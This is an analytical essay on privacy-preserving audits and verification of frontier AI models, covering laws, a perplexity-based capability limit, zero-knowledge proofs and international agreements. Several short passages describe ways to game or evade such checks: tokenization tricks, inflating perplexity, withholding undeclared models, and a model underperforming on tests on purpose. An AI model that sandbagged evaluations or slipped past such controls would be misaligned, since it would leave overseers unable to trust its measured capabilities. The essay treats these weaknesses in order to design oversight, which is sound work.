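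SB 53 deals with secrets mainly by letting companies redact the documents they publish. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

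Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full document alongside the redacted version would strengthen this rule with little extra work. An official who later obtained the original could use the commitment to confirm that nobody had changed the document since.

New York's law is similar to California's, but it gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents instead of 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

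The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The act also sets rules for access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must also publish a safety framework, update it every year, and report on new or modified models before deploying them, so an audit covers much more than benchmark scores.

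Other new laws concern the auditors. Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these bills, reports that California's AB 1405 creates a state register and bans unregistered people and firms from conducting AI audits. A companion law, SB 813, has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards for auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

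### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to act, accept outside assessment, and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

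The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) reports these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

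The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must set the standards that an audit would presumably check. This order could be useful if the auditors help make the standards testable. But the arrangement also lets each company choose both its auditor and its standards, and none of the deadlines covers what the auditor may see or publish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the question is fair. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit modelled on the US board that supervises financial auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. This proposal again relies on an institution to oversee the auditors, with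 technology in a supporting role.

### The five components in current plans

The table shows which parts of structured transparency the plans leave to people and contracts, and where a technical tool could help. "Accord" refers to the deadlines the companies agreed to in December.

| Component | Contract, clearance or legal duty | Technical tool that could help | Nothing specified |
|---|---|---|---|
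| Input privacy | *Frontier AI Auditing*: nondisclosure agreements, vetted auditors, secure rooms | An enclave for weights, user records and test questions | Accord |
| Output privacy | SB 53: redaction of published documents; SB 315: rules on publishing audit results | A program that releases only an agreed score | Accord |
| Input verification | SB 53: ban on false statements; AAL-2: comparison of documents with logs and interviews | Commitments to models, set-ups and unredacted documents | Accord |
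| Output verification | SB 315: an independent auditor, and rules on keeping the results | An attestation or proof that the agreed test ran | SB 53, Accord |
| Flow governance | SB 315: rules on access; *Frontier AI Auditing*: contracts with independent mediation | Signed policies and shared keys | SB 53, Accord |

Security clearances play only a small part so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* says AAL-4 may require them, because auditors at that level could see information that affects national security. At lower levels, it relies on background checks and professional penalties.

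### Audits that cannot become computations

The main practical objection to using structured transparency in these audits is that auditors do much of their work by talking to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else would know what to ask.

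The usual reply is that technical tools need to cover only the most sensitive exchanges. Suppose a company claims that it tested a model's ability to help make biological weapons, and released the model only after it passed. An AAL-2 auditor might proceed as follows:

1. Read the record of the decision to release the model.
2. Interview the person who approved it and the staff who ran the test.
3. Run a new test with secret questions.
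4. Check that the tested model is the one on sale.

An enclave could protect both sides' secrets in the third step, and a commitment with attestations could settle the fourth. In most cases, the first two steps need only a confidentiality agreement. During those two steps, the auditor might learn that staff had raised concerns about the test, or that a more capable version was already in use inside the company.

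Privacy-preserving tools can protect a company's secrets during an audit when the secrets are files, such as model weights, test questions or user records, and a calculation can answer the auditor's question. Companies cite these secrets most often when they refuse access. The tools don't help when the auditor learns a secret in conversation. If an engineer describes an unpatched weakness, the auditor will remember it, and only a contract, a security clearance or professional discipline can limit what the auditor does with that information.

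Better tools could make audits worse if companies offered them in place of interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to read instead of what matters most for risk. A score with a valid attestation looks more rigorous than an interviewer's notes, but it may describe the wrong model. Audit laws should therefore guarantee access to staff separately from any technical test.

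Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as part of a plan to slow development. US regulators already do something similar at large banks and nuclear plants. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators may come to identify with the colleagues they see every day. Tools have an advantage over people here, because a test that the evaluator fixed in advance gives the same score however friendly the evaluator and the company's staff have become.

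Deciding what to publish is harder to automate. Amodei would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo objects to giving companies any right to redact, and Edwards expects them to use it on political and commercial grounds. For a benchmark, the two sides can avoid the dispute by agreeing beforehand to release a single score. For a written account of how a company makes decisions, someone has to judge whether each disputed sentence reveals a trade secret or is merely embarrassing, and that person should not work for the company.

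## Use in agreements between rival companies or states

In an agreement between rivals, each party owns models and wants to check everyone else's. Each fears that the others will cheat and that they will use inspections to spy. A U.S. state such as Illinois can force a company to admit an auditor, but no court can force a foreign government to do so, and companies that agree to limits voluntarily can withdraw.

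The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the fear of spying prevents many agreements that would benefit both sides. Monitoring that is good enough to catch cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival can exploit. It therefore helps to ask for as little information as possible:

| Claim | Least information that would settle it | How a party could still cheat |
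|---|---|---|
| A model is within a capability limit | A yes or no about the committed model's score | Build abilities that the score misses |
| The owner waited 90 days before using a new model | The date of its commitment to the model, and a yes or no on whether the model ran in the next 90 days | Run a copy on machines nobody checks |
| The model in use is the declared one | A yes or no for each answer in a random sample | Use another model internally |

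The waiting period is the hardest to check. A dated commitment proves that the model existed by that date, so the period can be counted from then, but it does not show that the model went unused during the period. To show that, the parties would have to lock the weights with shared keys or account for the work of every machine that could run them.

### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI has called for coordinated action that includes slowing advanced AI development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The same announcement lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. A company that pursues this goal while supporting a slowdown when necessary has an obvious reason to want proof that its competitors are slowing down too.

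OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would apply to all the leading AI companies and loosen as safety methods improved. To pass each one, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not set the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

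Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Take a text of *N* tokens, and let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the logarithms add up to −5.545. The log-perplexity is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower scores.

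OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the company's scores while acknowledging that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

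### A private check of the limit

Several companies could agree to limit how low their models may score. They could choose a public model as a reference and allow the others to score at most 0.20 below it, so if the reference model scores 0.90 on a text, the limit for that text is 0.70. They could not simply set a fixed limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, and the same model would get a different score on other text.

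| Step | Component |
|---|---|
| 1. The parties sign the rules, including the reference model, the scoring formula, the dates of tests and who receives the result. | Flow governance |
| 2. The owner commits to its base model, and each party commits to a batch of unpublished text. | Input verification |
| 3. The parties reveal the text, and the owner runs the model on its own machines. | Input privacy, for the weights |
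| 4. The owner produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model's score on the text is within the limit. | Output verification |
| 5. The others learn only whether the model passed. | Output privacy |
| 6. If it failed, the owner stops developing it until the others accept its safeguards. | Flow governance |

The text only has to stay secret until step 3. Perplexity tests need no expert questions or marking, so the parties can use new text each time. An enclave could hide the text throughout, but then everyone would have to trust the chip.

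The owner wants a bad score on this test because a better score brings the model closer to breaking the limit. Training on leaked test text would normally improve the score, but an owner who saw the text before the commitment could train the model to predict it badly, so keeping the text secret until then still matters.

A pass result reveals far less than the scores OpenAI published. Rivals could still infer from it that a company had finished a new model, so the companies should test their strongest models on fixed dates instead of whenever one is ready.

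Existing proof systems are not ready for step 4 at this scale. zkLLMPoT proves nearly the right kind of claim, but only for much smaller models, and FlashProve's default proof covers a model's top choice of token instead of the probabilities.

Rounding is another difficulty. Solberg's integer version of one Qwen model had a perplexity 8.3% higher than the original's, which adds 0.08 to the log-perplexity. An error of that size would raise a forbidden model's log-perplexity from 0.68 to 0.76. The rules would therefore need to specify how owners convert their models for the proof.

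A developer could also game the formula by changing how its model divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names differences in how models do this as one of the measure's two obvious problems. If a model's total loss on a text is 680 and it divides the text into 1,000 tokens, it scores 0.68 and fails. If it divides the text into 900 tokens with the same total loss, it scores 0.76 and passes. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would prevent this.

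Another trick, inflating a model's perplexity without making it less capable, is harder to stop. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as its makers like. The parties could cap the penalty for any single token at 10, but makers could still raise a model's score from a true 0.69 to about 0.71 by having it give almost no probability to one token in 500.

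### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores and offering to work on shared measures. However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and notes that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two problems that Anthropic raised: a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

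The loss score describes the base model, which has learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning later teaches the model to solve problems, write code and assist people. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, so even a flawless private check of their loss would have given the same result for both models.

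Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov notes that halving the pace might still be worthwhile, but isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models. The estimate could also be too low, because a cap would lead companies to put more effort into methods it didn't cover. This makes Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning important, since that kind of training has its own alignment problems.

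Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, foresaw this weakness, warning that new AI laws assumed larger-scale pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, was the path to more capable AI. Caputo argued this partly on the grounds that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but progress in pretraining has since sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate. It takes under five months at the new one, which gives negotiators little time to agree on the next limit.

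Perplexity is therefore worth tracking, but being able to prove it privately does not make it the right measure to limit. Secrecy can even hide a poor choice of measure, because rivals who see only "pass" cannot tell when a model with an acceptable score has become much more capable. The companies could also limit the computing power used for reinforcement learning and test the finished model's abilities. The same design would work for any score a program can compute. But the finished model might underperform on the tests on purpose, so the companies would also need people to investigate it.

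### Proposals for international agreements

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development. Researchers had already proposed several such tools, most of them designed to monitor chips.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed an extra processor for AI chips in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It would sit next to the main chip in a tamper-resistant case, monitor how the chip was used and enforce agreed rules. For example, it could confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model. Its design and software would be open, so both sides could inspect them. The encrypting chips in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* have a similar aim.

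*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, combines six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that defeated one method would still have to defeat the others. This is a sensible response to deep distrust, but according to the report, many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

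Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, put less weight on secrecy. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training AI. The parties would track AI chips and check what they were used for. This would reveal more about each country's industry than a pass/fail test would, but it could also expose undeclared training runs.

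### Undeclared models

In the perplexity test, a company could submit a model that scores 0.72 and withhold another that scores 0.66. The proof for the first would still be valid. Requiring proofs for a sample of the answers given to customers would make it risky to sell the second model, but the company could still use it internally, such as to speed up its research.

Calculations on declared models cannot rule out undeclared ones, so the parties also need physical evidence. Large data centres need buildings, power and cooling, which outsiders can look for, and advanced chips come from a small number of factories. Small sites are harder to find. A country that declares a million AI chips and hides 20,000 has concealed only 2% of its stock. But if better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed to train a given model every eight months, then after two years the hidden chips could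 train a model that would have taken 160,000 chips when the countries signed the agreement.

An agreement on computing power would have to tighten its limits for hidden sites over time, which would require more intrusive searches. Whistleblowers could help, since a secret project needs staff, but they take much greater risks under some governments than others.

### Chips that the other side made

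Two American companies might both accept an attestation signed with Intel's or Nvidia's key, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the US government had pressured the manufacturer. American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. The country that hosts the machines could also tamper with them.

Using one chip from each side protects against false results but not against leaks. If the chips' results must match, faking a result requires compromising both, but if both chips process the secret, either one can leak it. Each rival should therefore keep its secrets on hardware it trusts and use proofs that don't require the others to trust that hardware. The perplexity check does this by having the owner run its model on its own machines while the others verify the proof on theirs.

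That solution does not work for claims that a machine did *not* do something, such as train a hidden model or run a locked one during a waiting period. Checking those claims requires trusting a monitoring device. The two sides could build the devices together from an open design, and each side could then pick some at random and take them apart. This would probably catch a side that had tampered with many devices, but it could miss a few altered ones.

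### Drexler's case for limited monitoring

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler argues that even hostile states often gain from revealing selected information, provided they can keep the rest secret. He gives three examples involving the United States and the Soviet Union: surveillance flights over military sites, inspections of missile bases and factories, and missile silos left visible to satellites. The flights and inspections were limited in how often they could happen and what the visitors could examine. Drexler compares these limits to the query budgets and filters of a computer system.

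More broadly, he hopes to ease the security dilemma, in which each country arms because it cannot tell whether its rival is preparing to attack or only to defend itself. Each country's preparations then alarm the other. If both could show that their forces were mainly defensive without revealing how to defeat them, both could relax a little. In AI, a company or country that races ahead because it assumes its rival is doing the same might slow down if it could see that the rival had stopped at an agreed limit. More precise control over what each side reveals would also make more agreements possible, because negotiators could accept a narrow check where they would refuse a broad one.

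The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles despite deep hostility, but such arrangements can collapse when relations worsen. The Treaty on Open Skies, which set the rules for surveillance flights, dates from 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

Missiles are also easier to monitor than AI models. A satellite can count silos, and building a new one takes months, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours. Drexler acknowledges that larger monitoring systems will be more complex, have more ways to fail and need the trust of everyone involved. He suggests that opening their design and operation to inspection would help build that trust.

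Accurate monitoring can also make a race worse. A company that learns from the perplexity test that its rival has a model beyond the limit may decide to catch up instead of waiting for the rival to stop. Drexler's argument works best when monitoring shows that the parties are holding back. When it shows a violation, the outcome depends on what they have agreed to do next, which Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves open.

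## Whether the trade-off between oversight and secrecy disappears

Even a check that releases only "pass" or "fail" tells a rival something, and a "fail" may be exactly what the owner hoped to hide. Supporters of structured transparency make claims of very different strength about this problem:

- The weak claim is that the tools allow more oversight for the same disclosure.
- The middle claim is that for some questions the evaluator can learn the answer and almost nothing else.
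- The strong claim is that oversight and secrecy no longer conflict.

### The frontier and who claims what

In 2020, Trask and his co-authors made the weak claim using an idea from economics, the Pareto frontier. Each way of running an audit can be plotted as a point on a graph. The further right the point, the more of the owner's information stays secret, and the higher the point, the more the evaluator learns. The frontier is the line through the best arrangements, where neither secrecy nor what the evaluator learns can be increased without reducing the other. Trask and his co-authors hoped that new tools would move this line outwards.

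Enclaves ease the trade-off between oversight and secrecy, since they can release a test's total score without the answers. But more detailed oversight still requires revealing more. A total score on 1,000 questions carries about ten bits of information, while an evaluator who also wants to know which questions the model failed needs up to 1,000 bits. The trade-off would disappear only if a single arrangement could offer both complete oversight and complete secrecy.

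The title of the 2020 paper *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* hints that the trade-off can disappear, but the text does not promise this and describes the tools as incomplete solutions. It claims to avoid the trade-off only for particular tasks, such as proving one's age without showing the rest of a driving licence. Bluemke and colleagues also write of "reducing trade-offs", and they claim that an auditor could run targeted tests and learn nothing beyond the results.

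The strong claim that the trade-off disappears is made mainly in advocacy. In *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Trask (2023) said that the tension over access "has a clear resolution" and hoped that AI could reach "perfect transparency around important safety questions". Tang wants AI testing to be open, private, secure and resistant to capture by any one group, without trading these values off against each other. OpenMined is more careful on its page for auditors, where it promises answers to specific questions and no other information.

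OpenMined's teaching material may explain some of the enthusiasm. In it, OpenMined introduces the problem as a choice between benefiting from data and keeping it private, and tells students they "can't do both", so any improvement looks like an escape from the trade-off. The Open University's *Structured transparency* has the more modest aim of helping people reason about the trade-offs in a particular information flow.

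### What the tools can remove

A formula from information theory shows which part of a disclosure the tools can remove. Let *W* be the owner's secrets, *Q* the fact about them that the evaluator wants to know, and *Y* the result that the audit releases. Write *I*(*W*; *Y*) for the number of bits that someone learns about *W*, on average, by seeing *Y*. Because *W* determines *Q*,

*I*(*W*; *Y*) = *I*(*Q*; *Y*) + *I*(*W*; *Y* | *Q*).

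The left side is everything the audit discloses. On the right, *I*(*Q*; *Y*) is what the evaluator wanted to learn, and *I*(*W*; *Y* | *Q*) is everything else the result discloses.

If the evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to pass or fail, the verdict carries one bit of information. The score can carry about ten bits, so the rest are extra. Releasing only "pass" or "fail" removes the extra bits. No tool can remove the last one too, because the evaluator needs it to learn whether the model passed.

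In the Senate statement, Trask calls information disclosed beyond the answer "collateral information leakage" and argues that the risk of misuse comes from this leakage rather than from the answers to appropriate research questions. If owners objected only to the leakage, preventing it would remove the trade-off between oversight and secrecy. But Trask also lists public relations among their concerns, and a company worried about its reputation objects to the answer itself.

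Trask's main example has the same difficulty. A researcher would combine an AI company's records with health data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, without seeing either, to find out whether using an AI system is correlated with mental health problems. Even if the calculation were perfectly private, a "yes" would still do the company great damage. Trask also compares privacy tools to a drug-sniffing dog, which leaves "almost no detectable tradeoff" between privacy and security. That is true only for travellers who carry no drugs, since the dog still exposes a smuggler's secret.

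Trask replies that with these tools, people no longer need to argue about whether to trust a researcher with a company's data, only about whether the researcher should get an answer to a particular question. This is an improvement, because a regulator can argue about one question in public. But the company and the researcher may still disagree about whether that question should be answered, and the tools cannot resolve that disagreement.

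### An answer is a disclosure

Some critics think the trade-off is unavoidable. *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity* (2013) describes privacy and utility as two views of the same thing, the amount of information published. That is fair when a statistics office publishes a dataset for anyone to use in any way. It fits an audit less well, because nearly all the information in a model's weights is useless to an evaluator with one question and can be withheld without hindering the evaluator's work.

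The objection is stronger when it concerns the people who receive the answer. *Revealing the Landscape of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Context of Data Markets* (2021) observes that secure computation seems to avoid the trade-off, but that the chosen recipients can still work back from the results to individual people. Narula (2025), who works on some of these technologies, gives the example of a friend who takes a screenshot of a disappearing message sent through an encrypted app. Encryption protects the message from outsiders but can't stop the friend from leaking it. Differential privacy can limit what recipients work out, but it doesn't stop them from copying what they receive.

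### Findings that are themselves secrets

Suppose an audit finds that a model can take over the controllers in a common type of water plant. The evaluator needs to report this, but thieves could learn from the report which weights are worth stealing. A design fault is even harder to report safely, because a useful report has to describe it. If a certain form of prompt switches off a model's safeguards, anyone who reads an exact description of the fault also learns how to exploit it.

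The usual way to protect a finding is to limit who learns of it and when. Software security researchers commonly report a flaw to the maker in private and publish it after the repair. This works if the owner can repair the flaw, and it keeps the finding from everyone except the owner and the evaluator. It does not help an owner who wanted to hide the flaw from the evaluator.

The secrecy may also be worth less than the owner thinks. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies to AI an argument that computer security experts have made for decades, that hiding how a system works does not protect it from attack. Attackers may find the fault anyway, while secrecy keeps away the people who would have helped to fix it. This weakens an owner's case for hiding the design of a safety filter, but it does not apply to the model's weights, since hiding them does stop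 other people from running the model.

### Reasons, and knowing what to ask

A test result can mislead an evaluator who doesn't know what produced it. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures in code. The feat looks less remarkable given that enthusiasts had posted many TikZ animals online, which could have been in the model's training data. An evaluator cannot tell from a test score alone whether a model has learned to draw or has adapted examples it was trained on. An evaluator who finds bad behaviour also needs some idea of its cause to judge whether the owner's fix will last.

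People also need reasons for the decisions an AI system makes about them. *Data Access and AI Explainability* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the harm people can suffer when they cannot see their own data or get meaningful information about its use. A rejected job applicant might receive a flawless proof that the audited model made the decision, but they would not learn from it that the model had confused them with someone else.

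A request for a reason can often be turned into another narrow question. An evaluator who suspects that the unicorn came from training data can ask how many TikZ animals the data contains, and the owner can release only the count. The applicant can ask which name and date of birth the model used. But this works only for an explanation that somebody has already thought of. In the summary of its own course, OpenMined says that trust in computations done with privacy tools also requires model transparency and explainability, and that people will still have to check that the results are accurate and fair.

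Choosing a good question takes knowledge of the system, and much of that knowledge is secret. Bucknall and colleagues accept that in many cases the owner knows best how to test its own model. Stadler and Troncoso (2022) describe a similar problem with data about individuals in *Why the search for a privacy-preserving data sharing mechanism is failing*. Analysts want detailed records because they can explore and reuse them for questions nobody had planned. The paper concludes that data holders have to accept an inherent trade-off between that flexibility and strong privacy.

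Stadler and Troncoso's main evidence comes from tests of synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Companies sold it as a way to keep the full value of a dataset without exposing anyone. Researchers found that the people most at risk were statistical outliers, often members of minorities, and that synthetic data protected them only when it lost some of its promised value. This matters for audits because investigators are often looking for rare events. Stadler and Troncoso mention financial fraud, whose traces are easily lost when an analyst sees only noisy totals.

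The comparison with AI audits is limited because Stadler and Troncoso mostly discuss data that leaves its holder's control, whereas an enclave can count rare events exactly without releasing the records. They also consider homomorphic encryption and differential privacy promising for well-defined, tightly scoped tasks, which is the middle claim. Their argument counts against the strong claim only when the evaluator needs to explore, as investigators did in the OpenAI incident. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022) favours tiered access, in which some users see more than others. This makes the trade-off easier to manage because only a few trusted people explore the data, but those people still see the secrets.

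### "Ideal for whom?"

The political objections start from the question "ideal for whom?", which Trask and his co-authors asked about their own tools. They acknowledge in their 2020 paper that the people with the power to design a system may have different ideals from the people who use it.

An audit can meet every agreed standard and still serve mainly the owner. Suppose an AI company and an evaluator agree that the evaluator will run one test and send the score only to the company. If the enclave works, the proofs are valid and each side learns only what was agreed, the audit meets the framework's definition of structured transparency, but nobody outside the company finds out whether the model is safe. Such terms are quite likely when audits are voluntary. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have minimal bargaining power, because an owner that dislikes their terms can refuse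 the audit. They add that a badly written legal duty could give evaluators too much power and endanger the model's security.

*Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) shows how a design can meet its specification and still be a bad idea. Apple planned to detect images of child sexual abuse without looking through customers' photos. Software on the phone would turn each photo into a short identifier, which the system would compare with those of known illegal images. The design did what Apple had specified, but Apple had not allowed for governments that might abuse the system to pursue political opponents. Critics from several fields objected, and Apple gave up the plan. Its director of user privacy later said that Apple could not have carried it out without endangering its users' security and privacy.

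*When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) uses contextual integrity to explain this kind of misuse. Privacy tools are often built as if privacy meant only confidentiality, but a perfectly confidential flow of information may still be inappropriate.

Defenders can fairly say that the framework was never presented as a way to choose goals. Most of these critics don't reject the tools either. Murphy and Shrishak think the tools have an important role within a wider system of rights. The Apple case also suggests that publishing the planned information flow and letting outsiders object before anyone builds it would be a practical remedy. An owner and an evaluator could publish an audit's rules in advance, including who will receive the result, without exposing the weights or the questions.

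### Narrow proofs in place of disclosure

A company could offer a proof of something minor and treat it as a substitute for openness. Murphy and Shrishak describe a similar move in advertising as "privacy washing". Under Google's Topics system, the Chrome browser worked out a user's interests from their browsing and used them to select advertisements. This reduced the need for third-party cookies, the files that let outside companies follow people from site to site, but it kept the prediction and targeting that many people had objected to. Google has since retired Topics, along with much of the wider project, because too few advertising companies adopted it.

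An AI company might prove that its model refused 98% of the dangerous requests on a test it chose, and then decline to publish its incident records, arguing that it has already demonstrated safety. Barbereau and van Gend (2025), in *‘Must Fix Trust’*, pass on a related warning from the legal scholar Michael Veale that once companies encrypt whole business models instead of private messages, people can easily confuse personal privacy with corporate opacity. A company that says "nobody can see this data" may be protecting its users, itself or both.

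These critics write mainly about advertising and consumer devices, so their evidence does not show that AI companies will behave the same way. A narrow proof, such as a proved score, is an improvement if the company would otherwise have disclosed nothing, but a loss if it replaces transcripts and an account of failures that the company would have published. For privacy tools in general, Stadler and Troncoso likewise recommend comparing a new method with simpler ones, or with releasing the raw data, instead of judging its guarantees in isolation.

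Proofs that are easy to produce could also put pressure on companies that stay silent. If four out of five companies prove that they meet a standard, customers will wonder whether the fifth does. This works only if someone other than the companies chooses the standard, since otherwise each will prove whatever makes it look good. A law could require a minimum of plain disclosure, such as incident reports, and allow proofs in place of disclosure only for details beyond that minimum.

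### Assuring an auditor and informing the public

Even when a confidential audit produces a valid result, the public may learn only that the auditor was satisfied. *Transparent to whom?*, a 2018 article on algorithms in companies and government, argues that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. By that standard, a confidential audit gives assurance but little accountability, because journalists, rival experts and the people affected have nothing to criticise.

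Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public scrutiny of evaluations compelling, but see alternatives to exposing every test. An official body could accredit evaluators who meet a quality standard. The researchers see an early form of this in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Evaluators could also publish more about tests in less sensitive areas and keep those that touch on national security private. With accreditation, the public must still trust an institution, but publishing retired questions and old transcripts would give critics material to examine.

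Full publication has weaknesses too. *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, and questions the assumption that anyone who can see a system can understand and govern it. Model weights are an extreme case, because anyone can download those of an open model but an ordinary reader can learn nothing from them. A verified answer to a well-chosen question may inform the public better than a trillion published weights, provided the public hears the answer and can find out who chose the question.

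### Dependence on specialists

Few people can check a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's design. Murphy and Shrishak note that the mathematics is a practical obstacle for lawyers and policymakers, and even for many developers and investors. They fear privacy tools will become a "technocratic" solution, imposed on people without their consent. Elizabeth Renieris, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why PETs may not always be our friends* (2021), accepts that privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) reduce some risks, but warns that relying on them too much could make privacy "the handmaiden of surveillance".

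The tools can also increase the power of the companies that run them. *The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2026) draws on interviews with 8 of the 16 manufacturers that had adopted Amazon Sidewalk, a network that connects devices through other customers' Amazon equipment. The researchers found a real benefit, which is that companies such as Amazon can bring privacy tools to a huge number of devices. But in doing so, these companies can also extend their control over the devices and the businesses that depend on them. The same risk arises in AI audits when the company being tested also supplies the cloud and checks the attestation, as Google did in the Gemini tests.

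People already depend on specialists they cannot check, such as surgeons and financial auditors. Open proofs have an advantage over an auditor's word because any qualified critic can check them, including one who works for a competitor or a hostile government. This requires the verifying software to be public. Bluemke and colleagues therefore call for open standards that work together, as the internet's do, so that no single actor "owns" AI governance. Open standards would give the public a choice of specialists to rely on, though the mathematics would be no easier.

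### A model's identity and an incident's cause

The trade-off nearly disappears when a customer wants to confirm that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that conveys nothing about the model. A commitment in a public registry can also serve as the identifier, and an attestation or a proof can link each answer to it. The customer learns only that the two models match, which an honest owner is happy for everyone to know, so the customer doesn't need to give a reason for checking. The owner still reveals some minor information, such as how often it updates its model.

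Explaining an incident is much harder. Suppose an AI agent that handles a bank's payments sends $2 million to a fraudster. According to *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, the first question after an AI causes harm is which AI did it. The answer can be complicated because one agent may be a group of instances running on several models. If the bank kept attestations, it could identify them all without learning anything about their design.

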